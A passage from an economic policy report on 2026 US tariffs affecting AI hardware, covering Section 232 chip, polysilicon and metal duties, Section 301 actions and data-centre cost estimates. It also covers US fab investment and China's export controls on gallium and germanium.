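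Commerce and the US Trade Representative (USTR) had until 14 April 2026 to brief Trump on those negotiations. Commerce then had until 1 July to update him on the market for chips used in American data centres, so that he could decide whether to change the tariff. In late August, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reported that the market review had not been published and that the data centre exemption still stood. The lack of publication is weak evidence of delay, because the proclamation requires Commerce to update the president but does not require it to publish the update.

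In the same week, reports appeared that the administration was considering a wider tariff, with duties on servers and consumer electronics, to encourage domestic production (Ramesh, 2026, *US considers sweeping new tariffs on foreign semiconductors*). These duties would cover the hardware that the January bands leave out.

Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, outlined a tariff policy on 2 September. He called it "targeted" and "thoughtful", and said that companies producing in the United States would not pay, while those that don't build there should expect tariffs, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* describes the exemption as covering companies that *commit* to American manufacturing. The difference matters for memory because SK hynix makes no high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the United States yet, but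 is spending $4 billion on its Indiana packaging plant. The company might be exempt at once if commitments count, but might have to wait years if only production does.

Lutnick compared his plan to the one for pharmaceuticals, under which companies apply to Commerce for individual agreements to move production to the United States. That model is harder to apply to chips, because the designer, the manufacturer and the importer of a server are usually different companies. Commerce would have to decide whose investment qualifies for tariff relief and how an importer proves which factory its chips came from.

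The latest threat came after the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth Arizona fab on 4 December. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that Trump said companies without American plants could face tariffs of up to 300 percent, depending on the industry. He did not list products or give a date, and he has not issued an order. The figure is a poor guide to the eventual rate because the countries that make most of America's advanced chips already have agreements limiting the tariffs on them.

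### Polysilicon

A new tariff on polysilicon, the very pure silicon used to make wafers and solar cells, took effect on 4 December 2026, also under Section 232. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives Into the United States* (2026), the proclamation of 6 August, justifies it mainly by the need for a secure supply of material for chips, but the tariff will fall mostly on solar power.

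The measure combines a 15 percent duty with minimum import prices. White & Case's *President Trump orders tariffs and price floors in polysilicon Section 232 action* (2026) sets out how they work. If a product costs less than its minimum price, the importer pays the difference as an extra duty:

**Total duty = 15% of the price + any shortfall below the minimum price**

| Product | Minimum price | 15% duty |
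|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | $21 per kilogram | no |
| Ingots and wafers | $100 per kilogram | yes |
| Solar cells | $0.22 per watt | yes |
| Solar modules | $0.38 per watt | yes |

An importer of solar modules priced at 25 cents per watt would owe 3.75 cents per watt under the 15 percent duty and 13 cents for the shortfall from the 38-cent minimum price. The total of 16.75 cents is 67 percent of the modules' price. If the modules were priced at 38 cents per watt, the importer would owe only the 15 percent duty, or 5.7 cents. Importers must also show that they will resell the goods in the United States at or above the minimum. If they don't file the documents, they owe the whole minimum price as a duty, on top of the 15 percent.

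Solar companies bear most of this because solar cells and modules are the only finished products on the list, which excludes processors, memory and servers. The minimum prices also have little effect on the chip industry's materials, which cost far more per kilogram than solar ones. A blank 300-millimetre wafer for chipmaking weighs about 130 grams and costs roughly $100, or nearly $800 per kilogram, well above the $100 minimum.

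The 15 percent duty seems to cover the blank wafers that American fabs import, because its list includes the customs codes for doped silicon wafers. It would add about $15 to the cost of a blank wafer, which sells for well over $10,000 after TSMC has printed advanced chips on it. AI developers are more likely to notice the duty in the price of new solar farms.

Companies building in the United States can import production equipment and a set quantity of polysilicon products duty-free if Commerce approves their "onshoring plans". Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) reports that Commerce filed the customs codes for this relief on 2 December, along with codes for goods in the same categories that contain no polysilicon. The duty on goods from the United Kingdom is 10 percent instead of 15.

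Unlike the chip tariff, the polysilicon duties are added to all other tariffs. White & Case could not tell whether the administration intended this or had overlooked it.

### Metals, minerals and chipmaking equipment

Section 232 tariffs on steel, aluminium and copper affect data centres more than they affect chips. They apply to the metals and to many products made from them, which can include server racks, cables, transformers and cooling pipes. Trump raised the main rate on steel and aluminium to 50 percent in June 2025 and put the same rate on semi-finished copper products that August. He has adjusted the rules since, and in July 2026 he tightened the aluminium measures and offered relief to companies that invest in American production. An H200 server subject to the chip tariff is not also subject to the metal tariffs.

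Chipmaking equipment has no Section 232 tariff of its own. Commerce investigated it together with chips and found that imports threatened national security, because the United States cannot make enough of some tools, such as advanced lithography machines. The January tariff excluded the equipment, but Trump reserved the right to tax it in the second phase. Such a duty would work against the aim of building American fabs, which rely on imported tools, including Dutch EUV machines for the most advanced chips and many Japanese tools. Exempting companies that build in the United States would remove most of that conflict.

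On the same day as the chip proclamation, Trump also ordered negotiations with countries that supply processed critical minerals, which include materials used in chips. He imposed no tariff on these minerals.

### Chips made in China

The United States already imposes a 50 percent tariff on Chinese chips under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the US Trade Representative to act against foreign practices it considers unfair. The tariff follows an investigation, begun during Trump's first term, into China's demands for foreign technology.

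A second Section 301 case deals with older types of chip, which China makes in large quantities for cars, appliances and industrial machines. In its *Notice of Action* (2025), published in December, USTR found that China had unfairly targeted the chip industry "for dominance". But it set the new tariff at zero until 23 June 2027, when the rate will rise to a level USTR has yet to announce. The duty covers 18 customs categories and will be added to the existing 50 percent duty, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation* (2026).

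The delay fits the trade truce that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, reached in late 2025. Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Schedules Additional Section 301 Tariffs on Chinese Semiconductors* offers another possible explanation, which is that Trump had not directed USTR to take any particular action. Either way, USTR has completed the legal work and can raise the rate without a new investigation.

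These tariffs have almost no direct effect on the supply of AI chips, because American companies don't buy Chinese accelerators. They could affect the cheap chips that control power supplies and fans in a server, but that effect is also limited because a tariff normally depends on where the finished product comes from. A company importing a server assembled in Mexico doesn't pay the Chinese chip tariff on the small Chinese chips inside it.

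### What replaced the emergency tariffs

In 2025 Trump also imposed tariffs on almost all countries under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Supreme Court struck them down in February 2026. The decision did not affect the chip and metal tariffs because they were imposed under Section 232.

The administration then rebuilt the general tariffs under other laws. It first used Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows duties of up to 15 percent for 150 days without approval from Congress. It then used Section 301, which has no such limits but requires an investigation of each country. Courts have cut back the tariff programme twice in 2026, according to *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (Almazora, 2026).

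The first of the new Section 301 tariffs took effect on 24 July. It adds a duty of 10 to 12.5 percent on goods from 60 economies that, in USTR's view, fail to ban imports made with forced labour or to enforce such a ban. Hsiao (2026), in *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs*, expected it to hit Asian exporters of textiles and electronics. Taiwan's rate is 10 percent. *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (TechNews, 2026) reports that an analyst at the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research thought this rate gave Taiwan an advantage over its competitors and that the tariff would have only a limited effect on its chip industry.

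On 25 November, USTR (2026) proposed a second set of duties on 14 economies that it accuses of building more factories than demand justifies. The proposal sets a ceiling for each economy that counts the forced-labour duty. Korean goods already face a 12.5 percent duty and have a ceiling of 15 percent, so the new duty could add at most 2.5 points (The Korea Times, *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling*, 2026). By the same calculation, it could add up to 5 points for Taiwan.

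The tariff ceiling is 18 percent for Malaysia and Thailand. Vietnam would pay up to 20 percent if it signs a trade agreement and up to 35 percent if it doesn't. China's ceiling is 20 percent, on top of first-term tariffs of roughly 25 percent, and would rise to 40 percent if the trade truce collapsed. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). USTR has made no finding yet on Mexico, which assembles many of the servers that American companies buy. None of these duties can take effect before a public hearing on 25 January.

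The proposal probably won't raise the price of AI hardware. In its notice on Korea, USTR criticises the country's memory industry, noting that two companies hold more than 70 percent of the world market for DRAM, the memory used in HBM. But according to *美 과잉생산 관세* (안, 2026), the notice excludes semiconductors and other goods covered by Section 232 actions, and its annex also excludes IT equipment. The second phase of the chip tariff is therefore a greater threat to Korean memory makers.

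### Terms for Taiwan, Korea, Japan and the European Union

The places that supply most of America's advanced chips and chipmaking tools have negotiated limits on the tariffs they would face in that second phase. Taiwan's January 2026 agreement ties its limit to investment. A Taiwanese company building a fab in the United States can import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of Section 232 chip tariffs during construction, and 1.5 times its capacity once the fab is finished. If TSMC were building a fab for 20,000 wafers a month, it could import the output of 50,000 wafers a month free of those tariffs, then 30,000 after the fab opened. A reduced rate would apply to imports above the quota.

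A company's allowance under the quota shrinks when each project ends, which gives it a reason to keep building. The quota is not yet in use because no broad chip tariff exists. When the American government put parts of the agreement into effect in May, the Federal Register notice covered car parts, wood products and aircraft components.

The United States has promised South Korea terms no less favourable than those it gives to any partner with at least as much chip trade, which in practice means Taiwan. South Korea's agreement doesn't say how a quota based on logic fabs would apply to memory companies. Tariffs on the European Union's chips would total no more than 15 percent, and Japan has an assurance that its chips won't face a higher rate than the EU's.

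These limits depend on each side keeping its other promises. For example, *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity* (Lee, 2026) reports that Korea's general tariff ceiling could rise from 15 to 25 percent if Korea fails to meet its commitments. As long as the agreements hold, most of the foreign supply that American AI companies depend on would be exempt from tariffs or subject to capped rates.

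### The measures as of 6 December 2026

| Measure and legal basis | Rate | Coverage | Main exemption or limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips, Section 232 | 25% | H200 and MI325X-class chips, and products containing them | seven uses in the US, including data centres over 100 MW | in force since 15 January 2026 |
| Wider chip tariff, Section 232 | not set | may include servers and consumer electronics | companies that produce or invest in the US; limits for Taiwan, Korea, Japan and the EU | under consideration |
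| Polysilicon, Section 232 | 15% plus minimum prices | polysilicon, ingots, wafers, solar cells and modules | approved US investment plans; 10% for the UK | in force since 4 December 2026 |
| Steel, aluminium and copper, Section 232 | main rate of 50% set in 2025, with later changes | the metals and many products made from them | products that pay the chip tariff | in force |
| Chipmaking equipment, Section 232 | none | | | possible in the second phase |
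| Chinese chips, first Section 301 case | 50% | semiconductors from China | | in force |
| Chinese chips, second Section 301 case | 0% | 18 customs categories | | rate rises on 23 June 2027 |
| Forced labour, Section 301 | 10% to 12.5% | goods from 60 economies | counts towards the ceilings in the next row | in force since 24 July 2026 |
| Excess capacity, Section 301 | ceilings of 10% to 40% | goods from 14 economies | semiconductors and IT equipment, in the notice on Korea | proposed; hearing on 25 January 2027 |
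| Emergency-power tariffs | | goods from almost all countries | | struck down in February 2026 |

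## What the tariffs do to costs and to where chips are made

A 25 percent US tariff on all imported AI hardware would raise the cost of an American data centre by about 15 percent if buyers paid all of it. The January 2026 tariff has a far smaller effect because it excludes most AI servers, but the wider tariff that the administration is considering could raise costs that much. Supporters of the wider tariff say it would bring chip factories to the United States. Tariff threats have probably helped win new investment pledges, but companies had already planned most of the American plants due to open before 2029, usually with federal subsidies.

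### How a tariff raises the cost of compute

The effect on a data centre's cost depends on three numbers:

**Cost increase = s × t × p**

**Compute that a fixed budget buys = 1 ÷ (1 + s × t × p)**

Here *s* is the taxed hardware's share of the data centre's cost, *t* is the tariff rate, and *p* is the pass-through, the share of the tariff added to the buyer's price. With a 60 percent share, a 25 percent tariff and full pass-through, the cost rises by 15 percent, so a $10 billion data centre would cost $11.5 billion. A company with only $10 billion to spend could buy 13 percent less computing.

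About 60 percent is a reasonable estimate of the share of data centre spending that goes to imported computing equipment. *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), a study by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, calculates 62 percent by multiplying computing equipment's share of data centre spending, 78 percent, by the share of that equipment the United States imports, roughly 80 percent. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that chips alone make up 54 percent of the cost of a data centre. If all those chips were imported, a 25 percent tariff on them would add 13.5 percent to that cost.

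Lower pass-through reduces the effect. The table keeps the 60 percent share and the 25 percent tariff.

| Pass-through | Rise in data centre cost | Fall in compute for a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| 94% | 14.1% | 12.4% |
| 80% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 7.0% |

### Who pays

American importers have borne most of the cost of recent tariffs. NBER's *The Pass-Through of US Tariffs* (2026) summarises research by Gita Gopinath and Brent Neiman, who estimated pass-through of 94 percent for the 2025 tariffs and 80 percent for those of 2018 and 2019. The New York Fed's *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?* (2026) found that nearly 90 percent of the burden fell on American companies and consumers. President Trump has argued that it fell "overwhelmingly on foreign producers and middlemen". The New York Fed's figures slightly support his claim, since the American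 share fell from 94 percent in the first eight months of 2025 to 86 percent in November, according to WDEF's *Consumers and businesses paid nearly 90% of Trump tariffs in 2025*.

These averages cover thousands of products, and AI chips are unusual. Nvidia's gross margin was 75 percent in its 2025 financial year, so it could easily absorb a tariff. Under a 25 percent duty, cutting its price by 20 percent would keep the buyer's total cost unchanged and still leave a gross margin of about 69 percent. Nvidia would also have trouble replacing American buyers, who take about 78 percent of new compute. If they bought 13 percent less, the rest of the world would have to buy 46 percent more to make up for it.

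Nvidia has little reason to cut prices for now, because demand exceeds supply. But the shortage also limits how much a tariff reduces the supply of compute. Memory production limits how many AI chips the world can make, and a US tariff doesn't change that number. As long as American companies still want every chip they can get at the higher price, they pay more for the same number of chips. The 13 percent fall applies to companies that can't spend any more.

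Many buyers do not appear to have reached that limit. Prices of random-access memory rose 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to ITIF's *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* (2026), but the big American companies still planned record capital spending. Smaller developers that rely on loans are less able to absorb higher prices.

Tariffs can also raise the price of domestic goods. Amiti, Heise and Weinstein, who studied the 2025 tariffs, found that American producers charge more when their foreign competitors pay a duty. The formula leaves out this effect, which probably matters little for AI chips, since they have no finished American substitute, and more for transformers and cooling equipment.

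### Why the point of taxation matters

Customs officers record and tax a server as a server, whatever chips are inside, so the trade figures for chips understate how much the country imports. The United States reported direct chip imports of $36 billion in 2023 and $40 billion in 2024, according to *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (Miller, 2025), a paper for the American Enterprise Institute.

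Americans used about a quarter of the $627 billion of chips sold worldwide in 2024, and American plants made about a tenth. Miller subtracts American production and direct imports from American use and concludes that about $50 billion of chips came in inside other goods. The true figure is probably closer to $100 billion, because he doesn't allow for American chip exports, which were $44 billion in 2023. CSIS estimates that roughly 80 percent of the chips the United States imports arrive inside other products.

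A tariff on separately imported chips would therefore miss most AI hardware and penalise companies that assemble servers in the United States. CSIS estimates that chips make up as much as 87 percent of the value of an AI server. The table shows the duty at a 25 percent rate on a $100 server with $87 of chips, assuming the other parts are duty-free.

| What the tariff covers | Server assembled in Mexico | Server assembled in Texas from imported chips |
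|---|---|---|
| Chips only | no duty | $21.75 |
| Servers only | $25.00 | no duty |
| Chips and servers | $25.00 | $21.75 |

A tariff on chips alone would give companies a strong reason to assemble servers in Mexico. If the tariff covered only servers, they would have a strong reason to assemble in Texas instead, because that would save $25 of duty on a product with only $13 of non-chip parts and assembly work. When the tariff covers both, assembling in Texas saves only $3.25, and buyers pay heavily wherever companies assemble the servers.

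Chips made in America can also incur the duty when they return from being packaged abroad. Intel and Texas Instruments make many of their chips in the United States and package them in countries such as Malaysia and Costa Rica. Malaysia supplied 24 percent of direct American chip imports in 2024. Miller argues that taxing these chips would punish companies for doing the most valuable work at home. Unless the rules excluded American-made dies, Nvidia would also owe duty on the dies that TSMC makes in Arizona when they return from packaging in Taiwan.

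The tariffs that the US Trade Representative proposed in November 2026 against excess factory capacity create a version of this problem. *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026) reports that the draft for Taiwan exempts complete servers, circuit boards, processors and memory. But the draft exempts power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers only if they are for civil aircraft. A rack finished in Taiwan by a Taiwanese company would therefore enter the US free of the new duty, while a Texas plant building an identical rack would pay the duty on its imported power supplies and fans. Companies can submit written comments until 5 January 2027, so they may still get these parts exempted.

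### Duties on what American fabs buy

A similar calculation applies to fabs. Gopinath and Neiman calculate a "production tariff" by multiplying each imported input's share of production costs by its tariff and adding up the results. They found that the 2025 tariffs raised it by 1.06 percentage points for American manufacturing as a whole, and by 3.9 points for makers of heavy trucks, who use a lot of imported steel and parts. Foreign competitors don't pay these duties on their inputs, so tariffs on materials and machines make the United States a more expensive place to manufacture.

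A Section 232 tariff on chipmaking machines would matter most, though none exists yet. If imported machines made up half the cost of a $20 billion fab, a 25 percent duty on them would add $2.5 billion. That would offset more than a third of the $7 billion the company could get from the federal tax credit for chip plants.

The duties already in force have smaller effects. Fabs use steel, aluminium and copper in their buildings and pipes, but these metals are a minor part of the cost of an advanced plant. The new polysilicon duty adds only about $15 to the cost of a blank wafer. *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Taiwan's government pointed to the exemptions for chip companies that invest in the United States.

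Metal tariffs also have a limited effect on data centres. In April 2026 the administration excluded GPU boards and server racks from these tariffs. According to CSIS, structural steel and cooling units are the main items still exposed. American-made cooling systems are also affected, because 30 to 60 percent of their content is typically imported.

### How much the data centre exemption could be worth

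Hsiao reported that imports of computer processing units, the customs category that covers most servers, came to $143.2 billion in the first half of 2026. A 25 percent tariff on all of them would have cost importers $35.8 billion in those six months, or about $72 billion a year. *AI Data Centers Paid $6B+ In Tariffs In 2025*, published by the manufacturing software company Instrumental, puts the tariffs that AI data centres paid in 2025 at just over $6 billion.

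The $35.8 billion is an upper limit on the duty from these goods, because it does not account for importers' responses. Some would order less, delay purchases or build abroad. The category also includes ordinary servers, and Taiwan's trade agreement would let some companies import a quota of chips duty-free. Ending the data centre exemption alone would raise less than this, since the January tariff does not cover Blackwell servers.

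The import figures also suggest that 60 percent may be a little high for the share of cost that a tariff would affect. Imports of processing units, at an annual rate of $286 billion, equal about 39 percent of the $740 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026. The comparison is rough because other companies also import servers, the four spend some of their money abroad, and the customs category leaves out networking and storage equipment. If the true share were 40 percent, a 25 percent tariff would raise costs by 10 percent.

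### The industry's estimate

The most widely quoted estimate of a wider tariff's effects comes from a June 2026 study by CCIA, which estimated that applying a 25 percent tariff to data centres would cost the United States $90 billion a year in lost output and put 243,000 jobs at risk. CCIA argues in the study for keeping the exemption, and its members include Amazon, Google and Meta, which would pay much of the tariff.

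The consultancy McKinsey forecasts that American data centres will cost $2.7 trillion from 2025 to 2030. CCIA subtracts a sixth to exclude 2025, which leaves $2.25 trillion. If suppliers passed on the whole tariff, costs would rise by 15.6 percent. CCIA then makes assumptions about how much planned building each of three kinds of developer would cancel, delay beyond 2030 or move abroad.

| Developer | Share of planned building | Part cancelled, delayed or moved | Effect on the total |
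|---|---|---|---|
| Big cloud companies using their own money | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Specialist developers and AI companies that rely on debt | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Others, including companies building for their own use | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **20%** |

A fifth of $2.25 trillion is $450 billion, or $90 billion a year for five years. CCIA assumes that each dollar of lost investment reduces GDP by a dollar. It estimates job losses using the rule of thumb that unemployment rises by half a percentage point for each 1 percent loss of output.

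The percentages in the third column are judgements, and the result depends heavily on them. If the debt-funded developers dropped 20 percent of their plans instead of 40, the total loss would fall from $450 billion to $315 billion. CCIA defends the higher figure by comparing the 15.6 percent cost increase with these developers' expected returns of 11 to 19 percent. That comparison is loose, because the cost increase happens once and the returns come every year. But debt makes these projects vulnerable to cost increases. A developer that had planned to fund 30 percent of the cost itself, and couldn't borrow more, would need about 52 percent more of its own money to cover the increase.

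The step from investment to GDP is weaker. CCIA estimates that 65 cents of each dollar of data centre spending is American output, and multiplies this by 1.7 to allow for effects on the rest of the economy. The 65 cents includes the profit that Nvidia and other American designers make on chips built abroad. During a shortage, Nvidia could sell those chips to someone else, and a cloud company that moved a project to Canada would still buy them. Without that profit, American output would be about 38 cents per dollar by CCIA's own figures, and the annual loss would be about $58 billion instead of $90 billion.

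Imports also matter for CCIA's claim that building data centres accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025. The underlying figure covers all information processing equipment and software, not just data centres. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by three Bank of Italy economists (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), found that AI investment had added much less to GDP growth than to total spending, because so much of the hardware was imported. The economists also expect the services sold from new data centres to add about as much to GDP as the investment did, so cancelling a data centre would reduce output in later years, a loss that CCIA leaves out.

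CCIA doesn't count the tariff revenue either. The projects that remain after the cancellations it assumes would pay about $56 billion a year to the US Treasury. That money would be a cost to the companies but not a loss to the country as a whole.

In October, CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) doubled the estimated cost to $180 billion a year and raised the estimated number of jobs at risk to 474,000. It still estimates that costs would rise by 15.6 percent. The totals are higher mainly because it forecasts more data centre spending and covers a later period, 2027 to 2031.

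The update adds that the number of processing units the United States imported from Mexico fell 9 percent between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. CCIA concludes that servers have become more expensive and that tariffs on them would raise prices further. But much of the increase reflects a change in the product, because an AI server from 2025 has far more computing power than an ordinary server from 2019.

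In the June study, a milder tariff of 10 percent would halve the loss to $45 billion a year, and a 25 percent tariff that exempted servers would reduce it to $36 billion.

### Other estimates

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that also opposes the tariffs and receives money from technology companies, used a different model. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) estimates that a 25 percent tariff on all imported chips would reduce GDP growth by 0.19 percent in the first year. The steps are:

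1. The United States imported $48.1 billion of chips directly in 2025, and the tariff would raise their price by 22.6 percent.
2. Buyers reduce purchases by 1.15 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, so purchases fall by 26 percent, or $12.5 billion.
3. This shrinks the country's $396 billion stock of computing and communications equipment by 3.2 percent.
4. Each 1 percent fall in that stock reduces GDP by 0.06 percent.

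This first-year loss of nearly $60 billion seems too high, at almost five times the fall in purchases. One reason is that ITIF puts the stock at $396 billion, a figure it derived from equipment in manufacturing. Four companies alone plan to spend nearly twice that in 2026. The same fall in purchases would have a smaller effect on a larger stock. On the other hand, ITIF counts only direct chip imports, so it leaves out the servers that would bear most of a wider tariff. For both reasons, its estimate is a poor guide to the effect on AI.

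In CSIS's worst case, a 100 percent tariff on all chips and products containing them adds $1.4 trillion to the cost of American data centres by 2030. CCIA also paid for this work. The $1.4 trillion is the full value of the chips in those data centres, but the same scenario assumes that only 60 percent of them are imported, which would make the extra cost about $860 billion. CSIS doesn't expect the administration to go this far. It estimates that exempting companies that commit to American manufacturing would leave "minimal cost" for data centres, since nearly all the large suppliers and buyers have made such commitments.

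*Tariff Armageddon*, a more independent assessment by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that the tariffs Trump announced in April 2025 would mostly not affect American competitiveness in AI infrastructure costs, and that access to capital was the greater risk. That finding depends on the tariffs' exceptions for some electronics, so it doesn't apply to a tariff without them. Exemptions also reduced what importers paid under the 2025 tariffs as a whole. Gopinath and Neiman found that importers paid an average of 14.1 percent that September, about half the official rate, partly because of exemptions and shipping delays.

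### Have tariffs brought chipmaking to the United States?

The administration argues that dependence on foreign chips is a security risk and that companies won't move production without pressure. Officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, favour giving each manufacturer a duty-free import allowance tied to its American investment, according to TechSpot's *New US tariffs threaten to make PCs, game consoles, and data centers*. On this reasoning, the threat of losing access to the world's largest market for AI hardware should persuade companies to build sooner and on a larger scale.

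Most of the plants now opening or under construction don't support this argument, because their owners announced them before Trump returned to office in January 2025.

| Project | Announced | Federal grants to the company |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first three fabs | 2020 to 2024 | up to $6.6 billion |
| Intel Fab 52, Arizona | 2021 | up to $7.9 billion |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2021 | $4.7 billion |
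| Micron, Idaho | 2022 | about $6.2 billion |
| Amkor, Arizona | 2023 | about $400 million |
| SK hynix, Indiana | 2024 | up to $458 million |
| TSMC Arizona, packaging and later fabs | 2025 and 2026 | none announced |

The pattern extends beyond AI chips. In 2023, as federal subsidies began to take effect, the German company Bosch announced a $1.9 billion conversion of a Californian plant, according to Fortune's *Trump's tariffs could kill America's multibillion dollar semiconductor manufacturing boom*. In May 2024, industry researchers were already forecasting that American chipmaking capacity would triple between 2022 and 2032. CSIS credits the CHIPS and Science Act with more than half a trillion dollars of private investment, though companies would probably have invested some of it anyway.

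TSMC's later pledges are the best evidence for the administration's case. By 2024, the company had promised $65 billion for Arizona. It added $100 billion in March 2025, after Trump had begun threatening chip tariffs, and another $100 billion in July 2026. The 2025 pledge included TSMC's first American packaging plants, which address the biggest gap in domestic production. Taiwan's trade agreement directly links investment to tariff relief, so the tariff threat clearly influenced the agreement.

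It is hard to say how much of the $200 billion is due to the tariff threat. Demand for AI chips was rising fast, and TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, as it would if it were responding to demand. Congress also raised the tax credit for new plants from 25 to 35 percent in 2025. TSMC started its fifth fab just before the deadline to qualify, so the credit explains the timing at least as well as the tariff does.

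TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, has said that chips cost 50 percent more to make in Arizona than in Taiwan. But at Nvidia's profit margin, the logic dies account for at most about 8 percent of a chip's price, so making them in Arizona would add about 4 percent to the price. Avoiding a 25 percent tariff would save far more than that, provided that the finished chip qualifies for relief, but companies would still face a long wait for new fabs and packaging plants.

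Critics of the tariffs focus on that wait and its causes. Technology lobbyists told Politico that the proposed duty-free allowances are too small and that results will take at least five years, TechSpot reports. In *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism*, Ma (2026) reports that TSMC's chief financial officer said in July that the company faces "physical constraints" in Arizona, including too few construction workers. Ma also cites an industry analysis that projects a shortage of 127,000 to 157,000 American chip workers by 2030. Ma writes for a Chinese state newspaper, which has reasons to attack the policy, but these points come from TSMC and the American industry.

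Tariffs can shift trade faster than they can create factories. China's share of American goods imports fell from 22 percent at the end of 2017 to 8 percent in September 2025, according to NBER, while India and Vietnam gained. Some of their gains came from real production, and some may have come from Chinese goods sent through other countries. Server assembly could move to the United States in a similar way and create American jobs, but the servers would still depend on chips packaged in Taiwan.

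A company building a factory that will run for decades also can't be sure a tariff will last that long. The Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs within about a year, and a future president could remove the Section 232 duties. A tax credit pays the company soon after it invests, whatever happens to trade policy later. ITIF therefore wants Congress to extend the 35 percent credit through 2030 and drop the chip tariffs.

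As a compromise, CSIS proposes exempting chips for American data centres from tariffs for five years, then raising tariffs in stages as domestic plants reach set levels of output. Importers would have to report each year on where they bought their chips and what they had invested. The delay fits the construction schedule better than an immediate tariff would, because most of the new packaging capacity will open in 2028 or later. But companies could build slowly to postpone the tariffs, unless the government also set deadlines for their projects.

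## Chinese retaliation and control of materials

China refines nearly all the world's gallium and about 90 percent of its rare earths, and it uses export licences to decide who can buy them. These controls have raised prices, stopped some car production and won concessions from Washington, but they have not visibly reduced the supply of AI chips. China has suspended its harshest rules until January 2027, but the ordinary licensing system remains in force.

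### How an export licence reaches an advanced chip

Most of these materials matter to AI because they are used in the machines that make chips and in the parts around a chip. For example, a Chinese refiner sells yttrium oxide, a rare-earth compound, to a Japanese company, which coats the inside of etching machines with it. Without the coating, the plasma that etches the wafers would also erode the chamber walls, and particles from the walls would land on the chips. The coated parts wear out, so a fab in Taiwan needs a steady supply of new ones.

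The refiner must tell China's commerce ministry who will use the oxide and for what before shipping it. The ministry has 45 working days, about nine weeks, to decide. If it refuses permission, an etching machine at a chip plant in Taiwan may stop months later, even though the plant bought nothing from China.

How soon a shortage starts depends on stocks and other suppliers:

**Months of cover = stock ÷ (monthly use − monthly supply from elsewhere)**

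If a company uses 100 kilograms of a material a month, holds 300 and can buy 40 a month elsewhere, its stock will last five months. Without those purchases, it would last three. Companies use very small amounts of most of these materials, so a year's stock is often cheap to hold if they buy it before the controls begin.

Purchasing records can understate this kind of dependence. *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026) summarises a Semiconductor Industry Association report, which found that American chipmakers buy 95 percent of their roughly $27 billion of equipment and materials a year from American, European and Japanese companies. Only 68 percent of those inputs are made in those regions, so $8 billion to $9 billion worth comes from factories elsewhere. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) puts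 China's direct share at just over 5 percent, or about $1.4 billion.

Chipmaking can depend heavily on materials that account for little of the industry's value. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) estimates that specialty gases and chemicals, a business worth roughly $5 billion a year, support a chip industry worth $1 trillion. A fab that runs out of one of these materials can't replace it with another.

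### Gallium

Logic dies contain almost no gallium, but AI data centres use it in other components. Gallium arsenide lasers send data over short optical links. Lasers for longer links are built on indium phosphide and usually have some gallium in the layers that emit light. Gallium nitride chips convert electricity efficiently in server power supplies. Silicon can replace gallium nitride in the power supplies with somewhat higher losses, but it emits light too poorly to replace the materials used in the lasers.

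China makes 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to the US Geological Survey's *Gallium* (2026). Japan and Russia are among the few other producers. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped producing it between 2013 and 2016, and Ukraine probably stopped in 2022.

Gallium is not especially scarce. It builds up in the liquid that alumina refineries use to process bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and most refineries outside China don't extract it. A new producer can add an extraction unit to an existing refinery in perhaps one to three years, without opening a mine. USGS lists new projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. The Australian project, at an Alcoa refinery, is designed to produce about 100 tonnes a year. Reported US use is about 20 tonnes a year, although the country also imports gallium inside wafers and finished components.

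The main obstacle to building gallium plants outside China is commercial. China began requiring licences to export gallium in August 2023, and the price in China rose from $240 per kilogram that June to $420 in October 2024, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025). Every export had to have a committed end use, which made it hard for traders to rebuild stocks outside China. But on 20 tonnes a year, a rise of $180 per kilogram adds only $3.6 million to buyers' costs, which they can easily afford. Such a small market gives investors little reason to build a plant that Chinese producers could undercut as soon as Beijing relaxed its controls.

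### Germanium

Advanced logic dies contain germanium. Chipmakers grow silicon-germanium at both ends of some transistors, where it squeezes the silicon in between and lets current flow faster. Replacing it would mean redesigning the manufacturing process. Germanium also goes into the glass core of optical fibre and the detectors that turn light back into electrical signals.

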